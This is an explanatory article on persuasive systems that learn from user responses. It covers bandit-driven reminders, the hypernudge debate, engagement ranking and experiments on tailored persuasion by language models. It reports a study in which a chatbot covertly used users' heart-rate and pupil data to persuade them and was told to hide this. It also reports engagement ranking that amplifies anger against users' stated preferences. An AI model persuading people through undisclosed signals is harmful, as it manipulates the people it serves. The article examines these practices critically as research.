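# Persuasive systems that learn from user responses: how they work, and their effects on autonomy and behavioural lock-in

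## What a feedback-driven persuasive system is

A persuasive system is software designed to change what people think or do without forcing them. Exercise apps, shopping sites, social media feeds and chatbots can be persuasive systems. Many of them record how each person responds and use that record to choose what the person sees next, which creates a feedback loop. The software can learn what influences people even when its designers don't know, and what it becomes good at depends on which response it measures. Computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers study these systems, but disagree about how much the systems influence people and when that influence is objectionable.

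### The loop in an exercise app

Suppose an exercise app sends a woman a morning message suggesting a walk, and a tracker on her wrist counts her steps. If she walks more than usual, the app raises its estimate of how well that kind of message works on her at that hour. If she stays on the sofa, it lowers the estimate. The app uses the new estimate to choose the next morning's message, then repeats the process.

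Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, tested a text-messaging service of this kind on people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The service began by picking messages at random for each participant, whose phone counted their steps. After that, the software estimated each morning which type of feedback on the previous day's walking, which type of encouragement and which of four times of day would most increase that day's steps, and it favoured the options that looked most likely to work. Participants got no encouragement on about 24% of days when the choice was random, but on only about 9% when the software chose, because it seldom estimated that sending none would increase steps the most.

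A larger trial helps to explain the vocabulary that machine learning uses for this loop. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied daily notifications in the app for Fitbit, Google's activity tracker. Each day the software had twelve options: six themes, such as planning or the benefits of activity, each sent at 6 in the morning or 3 in the afternoon. The reward is the number a learning system is built to make as large as possible, and here it was the relative change in a person's steps over the day that followed the message:

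reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the message − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

"Usual steps" means that person's average in the month before the trial, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends. For someone who usually walks 5,000 steps, walking 5,500 after a message gives a reward of 0.1, and walking 4,500 gives a reward of −0.1.

The team running the trial wanted people to be more active and, in the end, healthier. It used step counts as a proxy because those goals are harder to measure, but steps don't always track them. An hour on a rowing machine adds almost no steps. A message that gets someone out of the house today earns today's full reward even if it irritates her into muting the app next month.

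The policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on what it knows about a user. In the Fitbit trial, the policy's inputs included a person's age, answers to an entry survey, steps over the past week and ratings of earlier messages. The software used these to predict the reward for each of the twelve options and picked the option with the highest prediction, except on days when it tried one at random to keep learning. Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to maximise reward, often over many steps. Lee and colleagues used one of its simpler forms, a bandit, which in this trial predicted outcomes no further ahead than the day after each message.

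A language model is software that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore write new text. It played a small part in this trial, drafting five to ten messages for each theme. Behavioural scientists checked the drafts, and the learning software chose from a finished library of about 155 messages. Other systems let the language model write the messages that people receive, so they are not limited to a library.

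A rise in step counts is not enough to show that a persuasive system works. In the Fitbit trial, people who received none of the trial's messages walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month than in the month before. Spring weather or simply joining a study might explain the increase. A randomised experiment addresses this problem by assigning people to different versions by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in the version they get. When companies compare two versions of a page or message this way, they call it an A/B test.

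### Tailored once, or revised after every response

People tend to call any digital message with some tailoring "personalised", but the word covers quite different practices. An app that tells all its users to stand up at noon sends everyone the same message. A tailored message depends on a profile that the maker gathered beforehand, and keeps using that profile even if the message fails every day. A continually revised message depends on what the person did after earlier ones. *The Three Waves of Digital Nudging* (Beermann, 2025) makes much the same distinctions, using the terms static, personalised and dynamic.

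Lee and colleagues built most of this contrast into their trial. They randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days and analysed the 7,711 who met their criteria. One group received no messages from the trial. Another, the untailored comparison, received messages with random themes at random times. For the third group, the entry survey set the odds of each theme for the whole 60 days, so people who reported trouble with planning got more messages about planning. The fourth group had the learning software.

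| Extra daily steps in the learning group, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages tailored once, from a survey | 238 | 135 |

The survey-based messages did no better than random ones. Lee and colleagues trace part of this failure to messages about making use of one's surroundings, which often assumed pavements or stairs that people did not have. The survey group received the most of these messages, and users rated them worst. Unlike a profile fixed on the first day, software that tracks responses can stop sending such messages. The learning group's lead is less secure than the first month suggests, because by the second month its advantage over the random and survey groups was small enough to be chance. The team had chosen second-month comparisons in advance as its main test, and none of them reached statistical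 significance.

A feedback-driven persuasive system uses a person's responses to update the estimates on which it bases its next choice. Some devices respond to a person without learning anything. For example, an exercise monitor may sound an alarm whenever the wearer's heart rate leaves a set zone, but its rule stays the same however long she wears it.

Learning about one person also differs from learning about the whole population, and the Fitbit software did both. Every night it used each person's latest data to choose her next message. Once a week it used everyone's pooled responses to recompute its policy for choosing messages, so the first message to someone who joined late was already based on other people's reactions. Its predictions depended most on how much a person had walked before the trial, her weight and her age. The previous day's steps mattered less, and her thumbs-up and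 thumbs-down ratings were not among the important features. Much of the personalisation seems to have consisted of identifying which people she resembled.

HeartSteps, a walking app that researchers have tested in four trials since 2015, combines the two kinds of learning differently. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that the first version sent suggestions to 37 sedentary adults at random, with a fixed probability, and that the team used the results to form the starting estimates for a second version, which then adjusts them for each participant. According to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), the app bases the probability of sending a suggestion on factors such as the time of day, the weather and recent activity, and on its current estimate of when the participant is most receptive.

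### From persuasive technology to the hypernudge

Researchers studied persuasive software before it could learn from user responses. In *Persuasive Computers*, BJ Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts, and stressed that an attempt requires intention. A rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas doesn't persuade them, because no one intends the effect. Fogg argued that computers have no intentions either, so the intention behind a persuasive computer must come from the people who make it, someone who gives it to another person, or a user who adopts it to change her own habits. His later book *Persuasive Technology* has a narrower definition, "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors", which covers only the maker's intention.

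In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing options or changing prices much. On their definition, a nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake, in the same place for every customer.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argued that data and computing had turned this mild technique into something stronger. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps also leaves the driver free to ignore it, but if the driver misses a turn, it immediately calculates a new route from the car's position and live traffic. Yeung calls this a hypernudge, which here means a set of nudges personalised to one user and continually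 revised in response to that user's behaviour. In her account, the data readjust what the individual sees. They also go back to the designer, who can store them and reuse them for other purposes, and they reveal trends across the population that in turn alter the individual's options. She judges such techniques "extremely powerful", but she bases this on legal and social theory and on examples, not on measured effects. A gain of 200 or 300 steps a day is much more modest than her description suggests.

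Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, objects that the term "hypernudge" had never been properly connected to the original idea of a nudge. He points out that personalisation cannot be what sets hypernudges apart, because ordinary nudges can be personalised too. For example, one American programme texted school students about their financial aid applications, reminding them to start or finish depending on how far they had got. This required a short script and no elaborate prediction. Mills concludes that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time as feedback comes in, rather than a new type of nudge.

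This disagreement affects what one examines, even though Yeung had herself described a self-contained system with a feedback loop, and Mills seems to be right. Each instruction from Google Maps passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, since ignoring it takes almost no effort. But the instructions keep coming until the driver complies, arrives or switches the app off. The effort of ignoring them adds up, and anyone who checks the instructions one at a time will miss this.

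His boundary is less convincing. The student texts meet his one-line definition, since they also changed over time and in response to what students did, but he excludes them because they changed slowly and drew on little data. An exercise app that revises its choice once a day falls somewhere between those texts and a satellite navigator, and how fast it changes probably matters less than whether it learns from users' responses.

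### What the exercise app leaves open

How well the loop appears to work depends partly on the comparison. Aguilera and colleagues estimated that daily steps rose by 19% over 24 weeks with adaptive messages, against 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with only a weekly question about mood. But the study had only 168 people, and the adaptive group started lower, averaging about 2,300 steps on the first day against roughly 3,500 and 3,700 in the others, which left it more room to rise. In *NudgeRank* (2024), a much larger health programme sent 1.12 million personalised nudges in twelve weeks. People opened 13.1% of them, and those who received nudges walked 6.17% more than those who did not in one group of participants, and 1.89% more in another. Because the comparison was with no nudges at all, it doesn't measure how much personalisation added. Effects can also fade. In the first HeartSteps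 trial, suggestions to walk raised step counts over the following half hour, but the researchers could no longer detect the effect by day 29 (*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials*, 2018).

A feedback loop can serve the user's goal or someone else's. Someone who installs a walking app usually wants to walk more, so a system rewarded for increasing her steps roughly serves her aim. If the system is rewarded for purchases or hours of viewing instead, it serves the seller. Fogg already had a rough method for such cases, which was to list who gains and who loses. With a computerised slot machine that uses animation and narration, the maker and the casino gain while the players lose money and time. Users may also be unaware of the goal. Yeung recalls how Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the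 emotions they saw would change what they posted. The company defended this as an attempt to improve its service. Philosophers dispute whether this sort of influence amounts to manipulation.

The last uncertainty is whether the person can still change course. Mills remarks that a speed hump does not chase the driver down the road. A system that revises its messages comes close to doing so, and often the only way to escape it completely is to stop using the service. Participants in the Fitbit trial could easily get out by turning off the notifications. It is harder on a social network, where leaving the feed means leaving one's friends. Staying can also make it hard to change course. A woman who ignored every morning message in January may be ready for one in April, but the software may have stopped sending them because it learned that they did not work on her.

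## What the system learns about a person and how much that adds to persuasion

Persuasive systems that learn from their users all depend on records of what they sent and what each person did next. An exercise app, for example, might stop sending a woman morning messages because she took few steps after receiving them, which its designers decided in advance to count as failure. The step count is only indirect evidence that the messages don't work on her. Some records reveal a good deal about a person, while others mostly reflect the weather or what she would have done anyway.

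### What a system can observe

Ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a star score, are the most direct signal, but they are scarce. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, and so still rank posts mainly by users' behaviour. The Fitbit trial showed that ratings don't necessarily help even when a system collects them.

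Users supply behavioural data without any extra effort. In April 2023, according to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and staying on the tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether she would like it or comment on it. Even a person who never presses a button therefore supplies data when she pauses while scrolling. Whether she returns the next day takes longer to learn but is closer to what most companies care about.

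The time of day, the weather and a user's recent activity describe her situation more than her character. They still help a system interpret what she does, because someone who ignores a suggestion to walk in a thunderstorm may be receptive to it on a dry day.

Software can also estimate lasting traits. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists the data from which researchers have predicted psychological traits: Facebook likes, the wording of posts, profile pictures, credit card spending and smartphone sensor data. A trait estimate allows a system to tailor even the first message it sends to someone. But the software may misjudge how extraverted someone is, and even a true extravert may dislike the message it picks for extraverts.

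### Which appeals work on whom

A persuasion profile records how strongly someone responds to different kinds of appeal, rather than their personality. Designers often take these kinds from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose six principles include authority (experts recommend it), consensus (other people do it) and scarcity (it will soon run out). *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes two ways to build a profile, from a questionnaire about how readily a person complies with each appeal or from a record of their actual behaviour.

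People differ in how they respond to the same persuasive appeal. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, asked 179 students to rate 14 science-fiction novels and gave a reason for the selection of each book. Some reasons were neutral, and others contained an appeal, such as "Over a million copies sold!" Appeals to authority and consensus raised the ratings on average, but the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, report that appeals to authority work on average but can backfire for up to 35% of people.

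That 35% is best treated as an upper limit, because each student saw only two messages for each appeal. The estimates for individuals are therefore rough, and some of the apparent backfiring must be noise. For consensus, only 13% of the students had a negative effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. The students were also rating novels for course credit, which is quite different from deciding whether to buy one.

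Kaptein and Eckles ran a second experiment to test whether the differences last. Seventy students visited a mock online bookshop once a week for three weeks, and the differences persisted, so a passing mood can't explain them. This supports the idea that some people respond better to experts and others to popularity. The experiment can't confirm that an appeal puts the same people off week after week, because this time every book came with an appeal and none with a neutral reason for comparison.

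Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of this variation, which is a reason to observe how people respond instead of asking them what they are like. This fits the Fitbit trial, where messages chosen from an entry survey did no better than random ones. But observation takes time. Kaptein and van Halteren imagine an appeal that succeeds with 70% of all visitors to a building but on only 30% of the occasions when one particular visitor sees it. They recommend an estimate for her somewhere between the two figures, because a few observations can easily mislead. The fewer observations a system has of someone, the more its profile of that person is based on other people's behaviour.

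### When a response counts as a success

To build a profile, a system's designers have to define what counts as a successful appeal. Kaptein and van Halteren worked with a commercial activity programme whose users wore a small monitor and uploaded its data to a website. If a user had uploaded nothing for three days, the software emailed her a reminder, which might contain one of the appeals. The software used a tiny image in the email to record when she opened it. If she uploaded her data within the next 24 hours, the software counted the appeal as a success, and otherwise as a failure.

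Suppose she opens the email on Friday evening, means to do it, and uploads on Sunday. The software records a failure, though the reminder worked. Another user uploads every Saturday morning out of habit and happens to glance at the email first, and the software records a success. A longer window would catch more delayed effects but also more coincidences. Kaptein and van Halteren give a harder case, in which a digital coach tells someone to run for 30 minutes and she runs for 20 minutes, 14 hours later. The prompt may have partly worked, or she may have run for her own reasons.

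Another problem is that the system used uploads as a proxy for activity, which the programme was meant to increase. It credited a reminder when a user uploaded her data, even if she had spent the day in bed.

Even a well-chosen window and proxy leave the coincidences in, since some people act without any prompting. Suppose an app sends a message to 100 users who have been away for a week, and 42 of them return the next day. It is tempting to call this a success rate of 42%. But if 40 of the 100 would have returned anyway, the message caused only 2 returns:

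caused effect = share who return with the message − share who would return without it = 42% − 40% = 2 percentage points

Nobody can observe the same 100 people on the same day both with and without the message, so the usual solution is a randomised experiment in which one group gets no message. With 100 users in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 7 points or more about three times in ten, enough to hide the 2 points that the message added. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the app would need roughly 9,500 users in each group. One person generates far less data than that, which is one reason these systems pool responses across users.

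The 2 extra returns are also a net figure. The message might have brought back 5 people and irritated 3 who would otherwise have returned. Similarly, appeals to authority have a benefit on average, even though some people react badly to them.

A system that only chooses between two messages for the same kind of user can often rely on raw return rates. If it assigns the messages at random, and 42% of people return after one and 45% after the other, the second is ahead by 3 percentage points, however many people would have returned unprompted. Raw return rates are a poor guide when the system also decides whom to contact. If a message raises the chance of returning from 90% to 91% among regular users, and from 10% to 20% among people who have nearly quit, a system rewarded for raw returns would message the regular users, because 91% of them return after a message, compared with 20% of the others.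 It would gain one extra return per hundred messages instead of ten.

The reward in the Fitbit trial subtracts each person's usual steps, so a message doesn't look effective just because it went to a keen walker. This can't correct for things that raise everyone's activity at once, such as spring weather.

### What people respond to and what they endorse

Even a response that a system caused can be a poor guide to what the person wants. Furious and grateful replies to a political post both count as engagement, and software can predict replies without distinguishing between the two.

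Milli and colleagues measured this gap on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including who it criticised, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

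Twitter's own experiments had already established that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But users preferred the tweets that the ranking chose by only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), a barely perceptible difference. They valued the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. If time spent were a good measure of value, users should have clearly preferred the ranking's choices.

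Anger probably explains much of this. The political tweets that the ranking selected expressed far more anger than the most recent ones (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37). They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies, and made readers feel worse about the other side. Across all tweets, readers reported more happiness with the ranking, as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety. On this evidence, ranking by engagement mostly strengthens feelings of any kind, and it goes against users' stated wishes mainly in politics.

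The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may also understate the gap. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so the ranking partly influenced the comparison feed too.

A newer study of 715 X users found a mismatch that extended beyond politics. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes how the researchers scored each person on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and then scored the posts in two feeds on the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers think this happens because people engage more with content they disagree with. But people may still want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who values tolerance,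 for example, may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying. Milli and colleagues' simpler question, whether the user wants to see more tweets like this one, would capture that preference.

Users' stated preferences are also a flawed target. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by these preferences, anger and partisanship fell. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Still, the gap between what users endorse and what they engage with is large enough to matter when choosing a reward. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users set how much weight different values should get. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds.

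### Whether a profile makes a message more persuasive

Tailoring a message used to require a person to write each version, but language models can now do most of that work. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether a model persuades better when it has information about its audience, with results that look contradictory at first.

Matz and colleagues found that people rated advertisements as more effective when the wording matched their personality on some traits. They had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, write pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". In their first study, 120 people used a scale to rate which advertisement in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, ratings shifted 0.40 standard deviations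 towards the extravert's advertisement. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects (0.36 and 0.29), and agreeableness had no detectable effect. When they repeated the study with 471 people, the three effects shrank to 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. Telling participants that a machine had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities made no detectable difference.

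This design compares an advertisement written for someone's personality with one written for the opposite personality. An introvert may prefer the quiet version mainly because she dislikes the loud one, and she might like a good ordinary advertisement just as much. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked 440 people and then 804 more how persuasive they found real political advertisements from Facebook. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its appeal to open-minded people matched their own openness. Again, these ratings measure how persuasive a message seems, and people can admire an argument without changing their minds.

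The advantage of tailoring was harder to find when researchers measured changes of mind directly. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended an experiment in which a language model tailored political messages using ten facts about each reader, such as age, gender and party. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz had objected that such facts are too crude and that tailoring needs richer psychological information. Hackenburg and Margetts replied that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain these facts but can seldom obtain personality scores. They agreed that a null result from one model and one style of prompt doesn't show that tailoring can never work.

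The best-known evidence that tailoring makes arguments more persuasive came from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to argue one side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, for about ten minutes. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the opponents of each kind received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they faced.

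The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when they faced GPT-4 with the six facts than when they faced a human without them. This means that, leaving aside cases where the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64% of the time, not that it persuaded 81% more people. Humans who received the same facts did no better than humans who did not.

Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of the profile. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*). Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so the benefit could be large or nonexistent. The debates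 are stronger evidence that GPT-4 can out-argue an untrained person than that knowing the person's age and politics helps it do so.

Much larger experiments narrow the range. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after it. The team tried three ways of using personal information:

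- They gave the model the person's initial rating and her own written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this material plus nine facts about the person, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model to predict, from all this information, which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade that person most, and sent her the winner.

Averaged over all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. The average effect was about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation shifted opinion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they shifted opinion.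 A campaign that wanted to change minds would have gained several times as much from improving the argument it gave everyone as from personalising it for each voter.

The models in these experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of a profile. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that access to a profile improved their persuasion scores by 18% on average. Inaccurate profiles had little effect. But a language model played each person in this test by following a written profile. The 18% gain came from giving the persuader that same profile, so it is unsurprising. Five human volunteers also took part in 50 conversations, and their scores showed only moderate correlations, a little under 0.5, with those of their simulated counterparts.

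Real people are harder to predict. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice on matters such as investing or loneliness, and measured how much their beliefs changed. They then asked leading language models to predict these changes. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. A system that can't predict most of the variation in how people react has limited scope to tailor its persuasion to each person.

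### Signals that people don't know they are giving

A system might get round this limit by continuously measuring a person's bodily reactions as she listens, instead of relying on a fixed profile. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensed but Not Told* with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot, which argued against an opinion she had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the software gave the model a summary of how much her heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. It also instructed the model to infer her state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned only halfway through the session that the chatbot could use these measurements.

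During the first half, people rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale towards the sensing chatbot's position. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

The effect is large, perhaps implausibly so. A shift of 0.57 on a scale with six steps equals about 9.5 points out of 100, so the heart and pupil data would have to add as much persuasion as an average conversation in the British experiments. With only 24 participants, the margin of error runs from almost nothing (0.06) to 1.07 on the six-step scale. The comparison also mixes two changes, because the ordinary chatbot lacked both the measurements and the instruction to think about the person's state. In a preliminary test, judges rarely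 noticed any emotional adaptation when the model had the instruction alone, which suggests that the data did affect its style. But the team never tested whether the instruction alone would make the model more persuasive. An obvious next experiment would be to give the model another person's heart data.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot read people's emotions correctly. Its replies were more assertive when it had the signals, with 68% containing a question mark, compared with 92% when it did not. It may have been more convincing simply because it asked fewer questions.

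### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each team compared and what it measured.

| Experiment | Information about the person | Comparison | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first two studies | One personality trait | Advertisement for the opposite trait | Higher relative rating for three of four traits |
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | 48.7% higher odds of agreement, but possibly none |
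| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitudes, reasons and personal facts | Models without this information | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot without the signals or the instruction | 0.57 points on a 1–7 scale |

Tailoring can look more effective when the comparison is weak. Matz and colleagues compared tailored messages with messages meant for somebody else, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailoring with ordinary conversation with a capable model. Participants typed their objections during the conversation, so the model could learn what they thought and respond. A profile probably adds little once someone has spent several minutes explaining her views. This would also help to explain why a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, although conversations have other advantages, such as room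 for more facts.

The later experiments make the dispute over crude demographics, between Teeny and Matz on one side and Hackenburg and Margetts on the other, seem less important. Some models in those experiments had each participant's own reasons for her opinion, which are more relevant to a political argument than her age, but the gain was still below 1 point. Personality may matter more for advertisements, where there is less to argue about and tone has more influence, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

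Ratings of persuasiveness also change more readily than opinions do. After participants in the headset study were told about the sensing, the sensing chatbot's lead in ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the team found no clear drop in how much more it changed their opinions. The announcement always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings. Similarly, readers in a pretest judged the activity-monitor reminders that appealed to authority the most motivating, but in use these reminders did no better than the plain email.

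The least tested possibility is that tailoring works slowly, over many conversations. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that a chatbot can adjust its strategy to each reply and, over a long acquaintance, influence someone in steps too small to notice. Most experiments on tailoring by language models gave the model a profile of the person and one short conversation. None gave it weeks to learn which arguments had worked on that person before. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so further conversations would have something to build on. Whether they would add to the effect or have diminishing returns is unknown. The closest long-term evidence is the Fitbit trial, in which the software's advantage over random messages shrank over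 time.

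## How the system chooses the next message

After nine reminders, an app still has little data about a user. Suppose she responded to one of the two that quoted experts and to neither of the two that mentioned other users. If the app now sends her only expert messages, it may be relying on a chance response, but if it keeps rotating all its messages, it never uses the data it has collected. Exploration means trying an option that does not currently look best in order to measure how well it works. That option will often do worse than the one that does look best.

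One way to choose the next message is with a bandit, a learning method that repeatedly picks one of several options and shifts towards those that have worked better. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Duolingo, the language-learning company, explains its bandit by imagining someone with a bag of tokens in a room of slot machines, some of which pay out more than others. She tries many machines, tracks how often each one pays out, and gradually puts more tokens into the better ones. In a messaging system, each type of message is a machine, and a payout is whatever the designers count as a success.

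### A bandit for reminder emails

Kaptein and van Halteren studied an activity programme that sent four types of reminder email: a plain one, and three that added an appeal to authority, consensus or scarcity. For each user, the software kept a separate estimate of how often each type would get them to upload their data.

It needed a starting guess before it had sent anything. Kaptein and van Halteren expressed this guess, or prior, as a Beta distribution, which is a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. The curve is high over the rates that seem likely and low over the others. Two numbers determine its shape. The mean, μ, is the best guess at the success rate, and M is the number of real observations that the guess is worth. Together they fix the variance, which measures how spread out the curve is:

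variance = μ(1 − μ) ÷ (M + 1)

Authority had the highest starting mean, 0.52, because its messages had scored best in a questionnaire. Consensus started at 0.50, scarcity at 0.47 and the plain email at 0.39. All four had a large variance, 0.1. For authority, M = (0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 0.1) − 1, or about 1.5, so this starting mean had only as much weight as the results of about one and a half emails.

If a user has opened n emails of one type and responded to k of them, the new estimate is:

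estimate = (k + Mμ) ÷ (n + M)

Suppose she responds to one of her first five authority emails. The estimate falls from 0.52 to (1 + 1.5 × 0.52) ÷ (5 + 1.5), or about 0.27. Her record alone would give 0.20, but the prior raises the figure. If M had been 50, the same five emails would have lowered the estimate only to 0.49. A small M lets the software adapt quickly to an individual, but it also makes the estimate change sharply with every response.

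Kaptein and van Halteren used Thompson sampling to choose each message. Before each email, the software draws one random number from the curve for each type and sends the type with the highest number. If it always sent the type with the highest estimate instead, an early error could persist, because a type that failed twice through bad luck could fall behind a mediocre one and never be sent again.

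A type with little data has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces a very high draw and is chosen. As results come in, its curve narrows, and if the results are poor, the system chooses it less often. In the example, five emails halve the standard deviation of the authority curve, from 0.32 to 0.16. If the only alternative were a consensus appeal that the user had never seen, the system would still choose authority about three times in ten. Each type's chance of selection equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one, so no one has to decide in advance how long to explore.

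The method still needs data, and this system had little. Users received about nine reminders on average, or roughly two of each type if the software spread them evenly. The priors also proved too high, since only about a quarter of reminders succeeded. This encouraged extra exploration, because a type the user had already seen would usually look worse than an unseen one.

### What the reminder trial found

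The trial ran for six months in 2011. Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned new users of the programme to four groups and analysed the 1,129 who received at least three reminders. One group always got the plain email. A second got one of the two authority messages, which had done best in the questionnaire. A third got messages at random, and the fourth got messages the bandit chose.

| Group | Reminders that succeeded | Users who dropped out |
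|---|---|---|
| Plain email | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority messages | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random messages | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive messages | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The system was meant to make reminders work better, but the plain email, which had no persuasive appeal, had the highest success rate. Its lead over the adaptive messages is small enough to be chance, and a test found no overall difference in success between the groups.

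Kaptein and van Halteren base their case on how quickly responses declined as reminders accumulated, which happened in every group but most slowly in the adaptive one. In their statistical model, ten more reminders reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 14% in the adaptive group, 32% in the random group, 42% in the plain group and 45% in the authority group. The adaptive group's decline was reliably slower than those of the plain and authority groups, but its advantage over the random group could be chance (p = .13, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear 13% of the time if there were no real one).

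There are two reasons to be cautious about the slower decline. First, the model uses the same starting success rate for all four groups, so a steeper fall implies fewer successes overall. That fits poorly with the plain email's lead in the raw figures. Second, some groups saw more repetition than others. The plain group saw the same text every time and the authority group saw two texts, while the random and adaptive groups could see seven. People may have tired of reading the same email, in which case variety would explain much of the benefit without any learning by the system.

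The trial supported the idea that people differ in how they respond to each appeal. No appeal was better than the others on average, but the model fitted the data better when it allowed each appeal's effect to vary between users. This is a reason to try personalisation, but it doesn't show that the bandit had time to learn which appeal suited each user.

The company cared most about dropout, defined as uploading nothing in the last 30 days of the trial. The adaptive group's dropout rate was about 6 percentage points lower than the plain group's. But the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = .15), and the random group's rate was nearly as low as the adaptive group's.

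### How Duolingo handles repetition

Duolingo's engineers designed their bandit to account for the problem of repetition. The app sends learners a daily reminder to practise, choosing from a pool of messages that people wrote in advance. It used to choose at random. To build a replacement, the company analysed about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks. The data it later published record which message each learner received and whether they responded within two hours.

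Duolingo compares each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. Raw success rates would be misleading, because different messages go to different people. For example, a reminder about a wager on keeping up a streak of daily practice makes sense only for learners who have made such a wager, and many of them would practise anyway.

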